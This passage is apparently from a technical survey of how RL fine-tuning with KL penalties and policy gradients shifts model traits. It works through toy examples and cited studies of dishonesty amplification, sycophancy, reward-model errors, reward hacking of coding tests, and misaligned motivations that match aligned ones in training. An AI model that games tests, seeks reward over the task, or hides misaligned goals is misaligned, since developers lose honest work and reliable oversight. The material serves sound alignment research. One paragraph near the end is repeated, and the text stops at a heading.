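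At the exact optimum, all drift comes from selection, so the total change in a trait is the sum of these covariances along the way from the reference policy. This gives a test for real training runs. If the odds between two outputs with equal reward have changed on a training prompt, the run has departed from the penalised optimum.

A trait doesn't drift at all if it is independent of the reward among the reference policy's outputs. Zero or negative covariance at the start doesn't guarantee that the trait won't become more common, because the covariance can later turn positive. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the total change in a yes-or-no trait has the same sign as the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over outputs with the trait minus its average over outputs without it. As $\lambda$ grows, a few outputs with very high rewards can dominate these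 averages.

For example, suppose 80% of answers are honest with a reward of 1, 19% are dishonest with a reward of 0, and 1% are dishonest with a reward of 5. The average reward is 0.25 for dishonest answers and 1 for honest ones. Under light optimisation, the share of dishonest answers falls from 20% to about 18%. It then rises to 43% at $\lambda = 1$ and 97% at $\lambda = 2$, although a developer who measured average rewards beforehand would have predicted a fall.

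The same effect can occur without changing the weights if a developer draws several answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. In the four-answer example, keeping the best of four draws gives dishonest answers 54% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance formula for this method, which replaces the exponential with a power of the output's rank among the reference policy's outputs.

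### The closest policy is not the most honest one

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the solution as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. This is right in the sense that, as Dymetman proves, the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy among all policies with the same average reward.

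But the policy that reaches a given reward with the least KL divergence from the start can still differ greatly from it in honesty. At $\lambda = 1$, the optimum in the example earns an average reward of 1.24 and is dishonest 49% of the time. A policy that gives the "honest, good" answer 76% of the time and the top-scoring dishonest answer 24% of the time earns the same reward and is dishonest about half as often. Its divergence is 0.82 nats, compared with 0.30 for the optimum, mainly because it has to drop the poor honest answer and give the good one much more often. The penalty applies to that improvement as it does to any other change.

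The divergence always grows as the penalty weakens. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that it rises at a rate of $\lambda$ times the variance of the reward under the current policy. This rate involves only the reward, so two problems can have identical divergence curves while dishonesty rises in one and falls in the other. For example, swapping the labels "honest" and "dishonest" in the table leaves the last two rows unchanged.

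These results hold only on the training prompts and only while the penalty is on. If developers remove the penalty, as many do for reasoning models, there is often more than one optimal policy. For example, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether its answers are polite, rude, candid or deceptive. The details of training then determine the proportions of each kind of correct answer, whereas even a tiny penalty would make the optimum keep the reference policy's proportions.

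### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

The exponential factor also determines which reward errors do the most damage. If the reward model overrates an output by $\delta$, that output's odds relative to accurately scored outputs are too high by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. This may make no visible difference for an output that scores far below the best ones, since its probability is close to zero, but the same error near the top can determine which output dominates.

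Errors of this kind are common. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. The scores for a typical preferred answer had a standard deviation of about 2, partly because of harmless constant offsets between models. These offsets don't affect the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but that gap still had an average variance of 2.4 on ordinary chat prompts, though only 0.09 on reasoning prompts. An error of 1.5 points in the gap changes the odds by a factor of about 4.5 when $\beta$ is 1.

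Banerjee and colleagues also simulated a choice among three outputs in which the worst one had the noisiest reward estimate. In 39% of 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, optimising the estimated reward gave a policy worse than choosing at random. The noise was unbiased, but an optimiser uses only one set of estimates, and in many sets the worst output had the highest estimate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, isolate the effect of where a reward model makes its mistakes. They measure each output's true quality by its percentile among the reference policy's outputs, so that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy reward scrambles the ranking without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence at the optimum is then the same for every scrambling, but the average true quality is

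$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an output with proxy reward $u$. The exponential gives mistakes at high $u$ far more weight. The table below applies this formula to a proxy that ranks everything correctly, one that reverses the order of the worst half, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

| $1/\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
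|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Both faulty proxies misrank half of all outputs. Mistakes among the worst outputs hardly matter after the first nat of divergence, but when the mistakes are among the best outputs, true quality improves at first and then falls back towards the reference policy's 0.50. Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy that ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly is enough to bring performance close to the best possible at moderate divergence, even if it misgrades the rest.

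Their experiments fit this account reasonably well. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that another model checks. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40% of pairs of stronger ones, counting ties as errors. Policies trained on these rubrics peaked early and got worse. Refining the rubrics on pairs of very good answers raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 49% and delayed the decline. The fit isn't perfect, since a more diverse set of pairs gave slightly lower agreement (48%) but better policies.

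The theorem assumes that the proxy depends on true quality alone, so two equally good answers must get the same score. This excludes flattery and other features that raise the score separately from quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) covers such features by writing the reward as a weighted sum of quality and a spurious feature. If the spurious feature is independent of quality among the reference policy's outputs, it only weakens the pressure towards quality. If it is more common in bad outputs, it pulls the policy towards them, and this pull can grow until it outweighs the reward for quality.

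### Heavy-tailed errors

The exact solution requires $Z$ to be finite. $Z is always finite when the list of outputs is finite, but if rewards have no upper limit and extreme ones are not rare enough, $Z$ is infinite and there is no optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can go wrong in that case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

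*Catastrophic Goodhart* models the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. The paper's first theorem is that if rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a divergence from the reference policy below $\epsilon$.

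The proof builds such a policy by making very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, and the new policy produces rewards above 10,000 in 0.1% of its outputs but otherwise behaves as before. The rewards for those outputs average 20,000, so the overall average rises by about 20, at a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Using rewards above a million in 0.001% of outputs gives the same gain at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Continuing with higher rewards in a smaller share of outputs keeps the gain the same while the divergence tends to zero. If the rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

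When the extreme rewards come from error and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference policy, because the two behave identically almost all the time. A tiny KL divergence and an enormous reward are then no evidence of improvement. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow under a fixed penalty, in which case utility might still rise. They worry more about penalties that developers adjust to hold the divergence at a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how far any output's odds can rise, which would rule out such a policy because a one-in-a-billion output would stay very rare.

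Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat were close to a bell curve, which is light-tailed. The Pythia-based model's scores on random strings of tokens were also close to a bell curve, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.2, against a base average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

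These tests make the catastrophe look unlikely for those two models but don't rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score is evidence, but not proof, that the error is light-tailed. Rewards that a program computes as 0 or 1, and rubric scores with a fixed maximum, cannot have heavy tails. The reward could have heavy tails if an agent is rewarded with trading profits, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

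Light tails do not make the penalty safe either. In the four-answer example, no reward exceeds 2, yet dishonesty still rises from 20% to 76%. Kwa and colleagues do prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent and $V$ is unbounded, but this result relies heavily on independence. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies more among middling outputs. The most extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs, so stricter selection stops improving quality.

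Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and utility explains why overoptimisation occurred in earlier experiments even though the reward models they tested were light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy begins to overoptimise the proxy when the covariance between the true reward and the proxy turns negative. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of the set of policies to explain why this reversal should be expected.

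Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, a fact that Skalse and colleagues also start from. The possible lists of these frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. For a single prompt, the list gives the probability of each output. With three outputs, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same output.

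Suppose outputs A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 3 and 2. The proxy correctly ranks A last but reverses the order of B and C. Start with equal probabilities, for an average true reward of 1.67, and move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This shifts probability from A, mostly to C. The true reward rises as well, because the directions of steepest increase for the two rewards are only 38° apart. When A's probability reaches zero, B and C have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the average true reward is 2.4. From there the proxy can increase only by shifting probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 2.

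The path of penalised optima is a smoother version of the same route. True reward peaks at about 2.19 near $1/\beta = 1$ and then falls towards 2. It falls because the changes that raise both rewards run out first, leaving a choice that the two rewards rank differently, and not because the proxy gets worse along the way.

In larger problems, the path may hit many faces and turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when the path follows steepest ascent, each segment gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. The angle between the path and the proxy's direction therefore widens with each turn, which allows the path to point further away from the true reward.

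This leads to their stopping rule. Suppose designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. A step can then lower some possible true reward only if the step makes an angle of more than $90° - \theta$ with the proxy's direction. So training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in expected proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{(steepest possible rate of gain)}.$$

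In the triangle, the steepest possible rate is 2.16 and the rate along the edge is 0.71. With $\theta = 38°$ the threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops training at the edge, just before the true reward would fall. If the designers knew the angle was below 19°, the rule would let training continue to C, because no reward within 19° of the proxy falls along that edge.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the reversal happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, rewards and settings, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the reversal happens in language models, but it does show that a wrong proxy often causes no reversal. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. It also lost between 10% and 44%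 of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when some possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

For a language model, $\theta$ is hard to know. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or expensive expert judgements of the true reward. Training stops too early if the estimate is too large, and if it is too small, the true reward can fall as far as it would with no stopping rule.

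## How training steps change behaviour that earns no reward

The formula for the penalised optimum no longer applies once developers switch the penalty off. Many policies can then earn equally high reward, and the path of training determines which one the model learns. That path depends on how likely each output was at the start, the optimiser, and chance.

### Probability times advantage

Take a single prompt and a very simple policy, with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

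$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Raising one logit makes that output more likely and shrinks all the others in proportion. Write $J$ for the average reward, $\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

The term in brackets is the output's advantage, so each logit moves in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. An output's logit increases a lot only if its reward is above average and the model already produces that output often.

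Suppose that A is a correct answer written with false confidence, B is an equally correct answer with honest caveats, and C is wrong. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. A and B both have an advantage of 0.5, but A's logit rises at a rate of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ and B's at $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens even though they earn the same reward, and this makes the gap between their next updates wider too.

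How far does this go? In the limit of very small, exact steps (gradient flow), there is a neat answer. Let $s$ be the success rate and $Z$ the sum of the exponentials. The quantity $1/e^{\theta_A}$ falls at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{e^{\theta_A}} \cdot \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{Z}\,(1 - s) = \frac{1-s}{Z},$$

in which A's logit has cancelled. The same calculation for B gives the same rate, so the difference $1/e^{\theta_A} - 1/e^{\theta_B}$ never changes. If the exponentials start equal to the probabilities, it stays at $1/0.3 - 1/0.2 = -1.67$. The three updates also add up to zero, which keeps the product of the exponentials at $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.03$. By the time $e^{\theta_A}$ has reached 3, for example, $e^{\theta_B}$ must be 0.5 and $e^{\theta_C}$ must be 0.02.

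| $e^{\theta_A}$ | $e^{\theta_B}$ | $e^{\theta_C}$ | Success rate | A's share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 90% | 69% |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 96% | 75% |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 99.4% | 86% |
| 10.00 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 99.95% | 95% |

B's exponential can never pass 0.6, while A's grows without limit, so false confidence eventually takes over completely, though slowly. Reaching 99.4% success takes more than five times as long as reaching 96%. Between those two points, a developer who watched only the success rate would see it rise by 3.4 points and would miss the 11-point rise in A's share.

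Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They consider a policy that mixes several fixed components, with softmax weights that training adjusts. Under gradient flow, the weight of every component that scores below the best tends to zero. Among components that tie for the best score, the ratio of a larger weight to a smaller one always increases.

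### Outputs that share features

A language model has no separate logit for each reply, and any exact wording of a long reply has a tiny probability, so it is unclear what "the likelier output" means for a real model.

Shang and colleagues analyse a slightly more realistic policy, in which each output $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the weights. The logit then changes at a rate of

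$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle,$$

so each output also receives a share of the push on every output that resembles it.

This can reverse the earlier result for individual outputs. Suppose A has a probability of 0.3, and the caveated answer comes in two wordings with a probability of 0.2 each, leaving 0.3 for wrong answers. All feature vectors have length 1, the two wordings overlap by 0.8, and nothing else overlaps. Each wording of the caveated answer has an effective weight of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$, against A's 0.3, so it gains on A despite being the less likely output. The more common kind of answer now has the advantage, and the network's features determine which answers count as the same kind. This grouping can't be inferred from the reward, and it may not match the categories that designers care about.

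### The natural gradient keeps the odds

The ordinary gradient is the direction in which reward rises fastest per unit of straight-line distance in the weights. The natural gradient replaces that distance with KL divergence. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, $F$, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each direction in parameter space. A small step $v$ produces a KL divergence of about $\frac{1}{2} v^\top F v$.

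For the softmax policy with separate logits, the Fisher matrix $F$ maps any vector $v$ to one with entries $\pi(y)\,(v_y - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under the policy. The advantages average to zero, so applying $F$ to the vector of advantages gives $\pi(y)A(y)$, which is the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient is the vector that $F$ maps to the ordinary gradient, so its entries are $A(y)$.

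The update no longer contains the probability factor. A and B have equal advantages, so their logits rise at the same rate and their odds stay at 3 to 2 until accuracy is perfect. Following the natural gradient for a time $t$ multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{rt}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This follows the same path as weakening a KL penalty, with $1/\beta = t$, so selection is again the only source of drift.

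The two rules also give different predictions for the overall frequency of a trait. With $g(y)$ equal to 1 for outputs that show the trait and 0 otherwise, and $\bar g$ its average, the initial rates of change are

$$\text{natural: } \sum_y \pi(y)\,(g(y)-\bar g)\,A(y), \qquad \text{ordinary: } \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(g(y)-\bar g)\,A(y).$$

Under a natural gradient step, a trait's average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and reward. An ordinary gradient step weights each output by the square of its probability, so a few common outputs can outweigh many rare ones. The trait can then decrease even when its covariance with reward is positive, or increase when the covariance is negative.

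Suppose a model has one common long answer, which is correct and has a probability of 0.3, and 30 rare long answers, which are wrong and have a probability of 0.01 each. It also has 40 rare short answers with a probability of 0.01 each, 24 of which are correct. Long answers are right 50% of the time and short ones 60% of the time, so the covariance between length and reward is negative (−0.024), and the natural gradient makes answers shorter. The ordinary gradient makes them longer, at a rate of about 0.016, because the effect of the single common answer outweighs that of all the others.

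Something like this happens in real training. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to solve maths problems with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each output with others for the same prompt. On a given problem, longer responses were slightly less likely to be correct. Yet the average response grew from 585 tokens to between 858 and 1,044 in ten steps, and passed 2,000 by step 40, as accuracy rose by 26 percentage points.

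Lin and colleagues' explanation generalises the two formulas above. They split the covariance into contributions from different directions in parameter space, and show that the ordinary gradient multiplies each contribution by the policy's sensitivity in that direction. Length and reward were positively correlated along the most sensitive direction, and this outweighed the many insensitive directions in which they were not. The weighted sum correctly predicted whether responses would lengthen or shorten in all three settings they tested. In one, the prompt required a direct answer within 32 tokens, and responses shrank from about 29 tokens to 8 in five steps.

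They also replaced the first step with a damped natural gradient, which reduces the extra weight on sensitive directions. At the same KL divergence, this removed 85% to 87% of the predicted growth in log length and kept 87% to 96% of the predicted gain in accuracy. So, to a first approximation, most of the early lengthening was unnecessary for the early reward.

The tendency to write longer responses was already in the model. Before any reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues shifted the weights once along the most sensitive direction, which they had estimated from unlabelled outputs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 13.8 points, and responses became 4.2 times as long. However, they took the size of the shift from a trained model, so the reward still had some influence on the procedure.

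The first-order figures are a poor guide to what a full run without lengthening would achieve. Lin and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, and stored the working weights at low precision. When they replayed the first real step, its net effect on length was slightly negative. They argue that the lengthening part of each step accumulates because its direction stays consistent, unlike the rest of the step. When they damped the sensitive directions throughout training, mild damping reduced length with little loss of accuracy, but strong damping reduced accuracy considerably.

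### Does training find the nearest optimum?

A theorem by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in *RL's Razor* (2025) seems to contradict the softmax result. They prove that policy gradient with rewards of 0 or 1 and no penalty converges to the policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence, among policies that always succeed. They offer this as an explanation for their experimental finding that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does.

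In the three-answer example, the closest successful policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its divergence from the starting policy is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Gradient flow moves toward a policy that always gives A, whose divergence is $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats, so the two results cannot describe the same process.

Training steps do not change behaviour that earns no reward. In the proof of the theorem, training alternates between two steps. The first samples from the policy and keeps only the successes, and the second fits the policy to those successes as closely as possible. If the ratio of A to B starts at 60 to 40, discarding the failures leaves it unchanged, and a complete fit reproduces it exactly.

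An ordinary gradient step is only the beginning of such a fit. With the target fixed at 60 to 40, the fit first moves A's logit further than B's, so A temporarily gets ahead, and B catches up later. Policy-gradient training instead draws new outputs after every step, from a policy in which A is already ahead, and those outputs become the new target. The small lead that a complete fit would have erased therefore becomes permanent and then grows.

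The theorem also assumes that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, meaning that any blend of two such policies is in the set as well. A neural network need not satisfy this, but softmax logits over three outputs do, since they can represent (or approach) every distribution. The disagreement comes instead from the size and kind of step. Complete refitting and the natural gradient both keep the odds between equally rewarded outputs, while small Euclidean steps with fresh samples after each change those odds.

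The theorem is only partly reassuring. Reinforcement learning may well keep a model closer to where it started than other kinds of training do, but it doesn't always preserve the starting proportions of unrewarded traits. Those proportions change even in a case with three outputs and exact gradients.

### Sampling noise

Exact gradients are a fiction too. In practice, the policy writes a small group of outputs for each prompt, and the update uses only those. For the softmax policy, if $n_y$ of the $n$ outputs in a group are $y$, its logit changes by

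$$\Delta \theta_y = \alpha\, \frac{n_y}{n}\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group. The formula has the same shape as before, with the observed frequency in place of the probability.

With groups of eight and the same starting point, A appears 2.4 times on average and B 1.6 times. But about a quarter of groups contain more Bs than As, and a training step on such a group favours B. If this happens several times early on, B becomes the more likely answer, and from then on updates favour B on average.

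Noise can eliminate a variant even when the update rule is neutral. Suppose a developer collects a fixed number of successes in each round and refits the policy to them exactly, as in the idealised proof. If A makes up 60% of the successes now, it will make up 60% of the next round's on average, but the actual share will vary. Eventually a round will contain only As or only Bs, and the other variant cannot return. Because A's expected share stays at 60%, A survives in 60% of runs and B in the other 40%. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene with no effect on survival can spread through an entire small population by chance.

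Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the result, simulated the gradient version in 2026. Its researchers repeatedly trained a three-action softmax policy that started with equal probabilities on the two best actions. Exact gradients would have kept those probabilities equal, but the sampled runs drifted towards one action or the other and then tended to stay there. The runs spread further apart when batches were small and steps were large.

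A trait can drift in one run because of noise alone, and a developer who has only one run cannot tell whether that happened. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps, because drift caused by noise varies in direction between runs, while drift caused by selection or by the amplification of a starting preference goes the same way each time.

The reward may also slightly favour a behaviour that it appears to ignore. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a hidden trait can pass from a judge model to the policy it scores. To isolate the part of the score responsible, the researchers had a second judge score every completion. They split the first judge's reward into the mean of the two scores and half their difference, then trained on the mean alone. The policy still changed and learned the required format, but the trait no longer transferred in either of the two set-ups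 tested. The half-difference they had removed made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. In two set-ups, replacing the scores in each group of eight with their ranks made no detectable difference to the transfer, so the order of the outputs was enough to pass on the trait.

A few per cent is easy to overlook. When a reward "mostly" measures something other than a given trait, researchers should run a test like this before concluding that the trait is unrewarded and that training dynamics changed it.

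### Policies that look alike in training

The equal-reward result becomes more worrying when A and B differ in the model's motivation. Geodesic models a policy as a mixture of three patterns of cognition, representing competing motivations. The ineffective pattern usually fails the task. The aligned pattern usually succeeds, both in training and elsewhere. The misaligned pattern succeeds just as often in training but usually fails outside it.

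The mathematics is the same as in the earlier example, with motivations in place of answers. Suppose a model starts out following an aligned pattern 30% of the time, a misaligned one 20% of the time and an ineffective one 50% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the aligned and misaligned patterns always succeed in training. By the time the success rate reaches 99.4%, 86% of the successes come from the aligned pattern. If the 30% and 20% are swapped, 86% come from the misaligned pattern instead. The two runs have identical training curves, so only the model's behaviour on other tasks can distinguish them.

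Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave the same way. The results depend on the softmax parameterisation, a single task and a tiny number of actions. A list of three motivations is also clearly different from whatever a large network contains.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which part of this account can be checked. They prefixed each of 375 multiple-choice science questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Both characters give their names. Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

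The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding only correct answers. The probability of answering as Alice went to 1. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same in both cases, so the model had not lost the knowledge. Training on B instead had the reverse effect, and the model came to answer as Bob. This is spillover, or drift in one situation caused by weight changes rewarded in another.

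The pattern also appeared in larger models, including a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and in a version where the two characters were identified by reasoning in English or Chinese instead of by name. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained a model with six kinds of task, and it learned to refuse whichever three were left out of training. Another model had tasks marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those, but performance on 2026 and 2027 tasks lagged, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve performance on 2027 tasks. This is a problem for the proposal to keep a deployed model safe by continually training it on recent tasks, because each round may fix only the year it covers.

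This result may not carry over to ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately linked the two behaviours, and they say that natural failures may look quite different. Alice and Bob also earn very different rewards on A, so the experiment shows that training selects a whole bundle of behaviour when part of it earns reward. It doesn't test whether the more likely of two equally rewarded bundles becomes more common relative to the other. Geodesic lists a test of this as an open experiment, in which researchers would train a model to show a harmless quirk in a varying share of its successful attempts, then measure how the quirk's final frequency depends on the starting share.

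### When a worse output gains first

Probability times advantage can also favour an output with a lower reward, at least for a while. Geodesic gives the example of a coding model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly or use a hack that always passes the tests. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and the hack earns 1, so always using the hack maximises reward.

Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 0.8, a hack earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If the model starts with 10% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 89% failures, the average reward is 0.09. The honest attempt's logit rises at $0.1 \times 0.71 = 0.071$ and the hack's at only $0.01 \times 0.91 = 0.009$, so the model learns to do the task properly. Once 99% of attempts are honest and 1% are hacks, the average reward is 0.802, slightly above what an honest attempt earns. Honest attempts then have an advantage of −0.002 and hacks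 have one of 0.198, so hacks start to replace honest attempts. Under exact gradient flow, the share of hacks always approaches 100% eventually.

A favourable starting point therefore delays hacking. The delay may outlast training, since developers stop at some point, but it isn't guaranteed. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups, some starting points that were safe under exact gradients still led to hacking in a fraction of runs, because the policy happened to sample the hack early.

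The same mechanism can keep a policy from learning a better answer. Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.5 and has a probability of 30%, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit rises at $0.3 \times 0.34 = 0.102$ and the good one's at $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$, about a twelfth as fast. Once mediocre answers dominate, the policy rarely samples the good one and progress nearly stops, a trap that Shang and colleagues identified.

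If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero, the average reward drops to 0.01 and only the good answer has a positive advantage. Its logit rises at 0.0099, a little faster than before, while the mediocre answer's logit falls. The policy reaches the good answer sooner with the faulty reward than with the correct reward.

Shang and colleagues find that giving a program partial credit for passing some of its tests can hurt training when the starting policy is much more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. Overrating a poor output can also slow learning, even if another output still earns the highest reward. The researchers also devised versions of ranking accuracy that weight a reward model's mistakes by how much they harm training. These usually predicted performance after RLHF better than the standard measure, though the correlation was sometimes still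 weak.

The benefit of marking the mediocre answer down depends on where the policy starts, and would have been small if good answers had already been common. It is also measured only against the true objective as the reward's designers define it for the task. If a reward error helps a model learn to write correct code faster, we still can't infer how it affects the model's candour.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

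The traits discussed so far appear in answers to a single prompt. Developers train models on thousands of environments at once, and a habit that earns a little reward in all of them may develop differently from a trick that earns a lot in one.

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of cognition spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, and its final frequency also depends on how likely it was beforehand. The model's proponents compare this to updating a prior on evidence. The comparison is exact for the natural gradient, which leaves the prior odds between equally rewarded patterns unchanged. The ordinary softmax gradient magnifies those odds, so the prior counts for more than it would under Bayes' rule.

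*Physics of RL* turns the idea into a toy model of reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour according to what the grader will score highly. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't. The model tracks how often such reasoning occurs in each environment and how well the policy does with and without it. Whichever way of working earns more reward becomes more common. Both ways also improve with use, each at a rate called its learnability, and part of what the policy learns in one environment transfers to similar ones.

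In a single environment, reward-seeking wins out over the direct approach if it starts with a higher success rate and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win if it starts level or behind but improves much faster. With many environments, transfer between them also becomes important. Suppose each environment passes on a tenth of its update to every other environment. A habit that appears in 100 environments then gets $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times the update in each that it would get from that environment alone. A trick that works in only one environment, such as knowing the quirks of one test suite, gets no such boost.

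Training in a variety of environments can favour a general habit over local tricks, even when the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps. If the developer uses them all in one environment, a local trick and a general habit each get 1,000 steps of practice. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10 steps, while a general habit that transfers perfectly still gets 1,000. If nothing transfers, the general habit also gets only 10 steps per environment and has no advantage.

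The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even when it starts out rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to take over, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Simulations with differing environments showed the same trend, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and its skills transferred at least as well as direct skills.

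The model's result depends mostly on those two conditions, which are assumptions. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help the policy do it while thinking about the grader, which its author considers probably unrealistic. One reader objected that skills should carry a penalty. If reasoning about the grader only works on top of ordinary competence in each environment, training may not favour adding it. Another thought that context-specific motivations could well be easier to learn, since they make the effective strategy more salient. Reward-seeking has appeared in trained models, but a toy model with free parameters cannot settle when to expect it.

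Honest problem-solving can also work across environments, so variety alone would strengthen that habit too. Which of the two habits gains more depends on how much reward each earns, how common each was before training, and how well each transfers.

Measurements could help settle such questions. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test arguments they have mostly made in words. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

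Honest problem-solving can also work across environments, so a variety of environments would by itself strengthen that habit too. Which of the two habits gains more depends on how much reward each earns, how common each was before training, and how well each transfers.

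## How changes to shared weights carry other behaviour along

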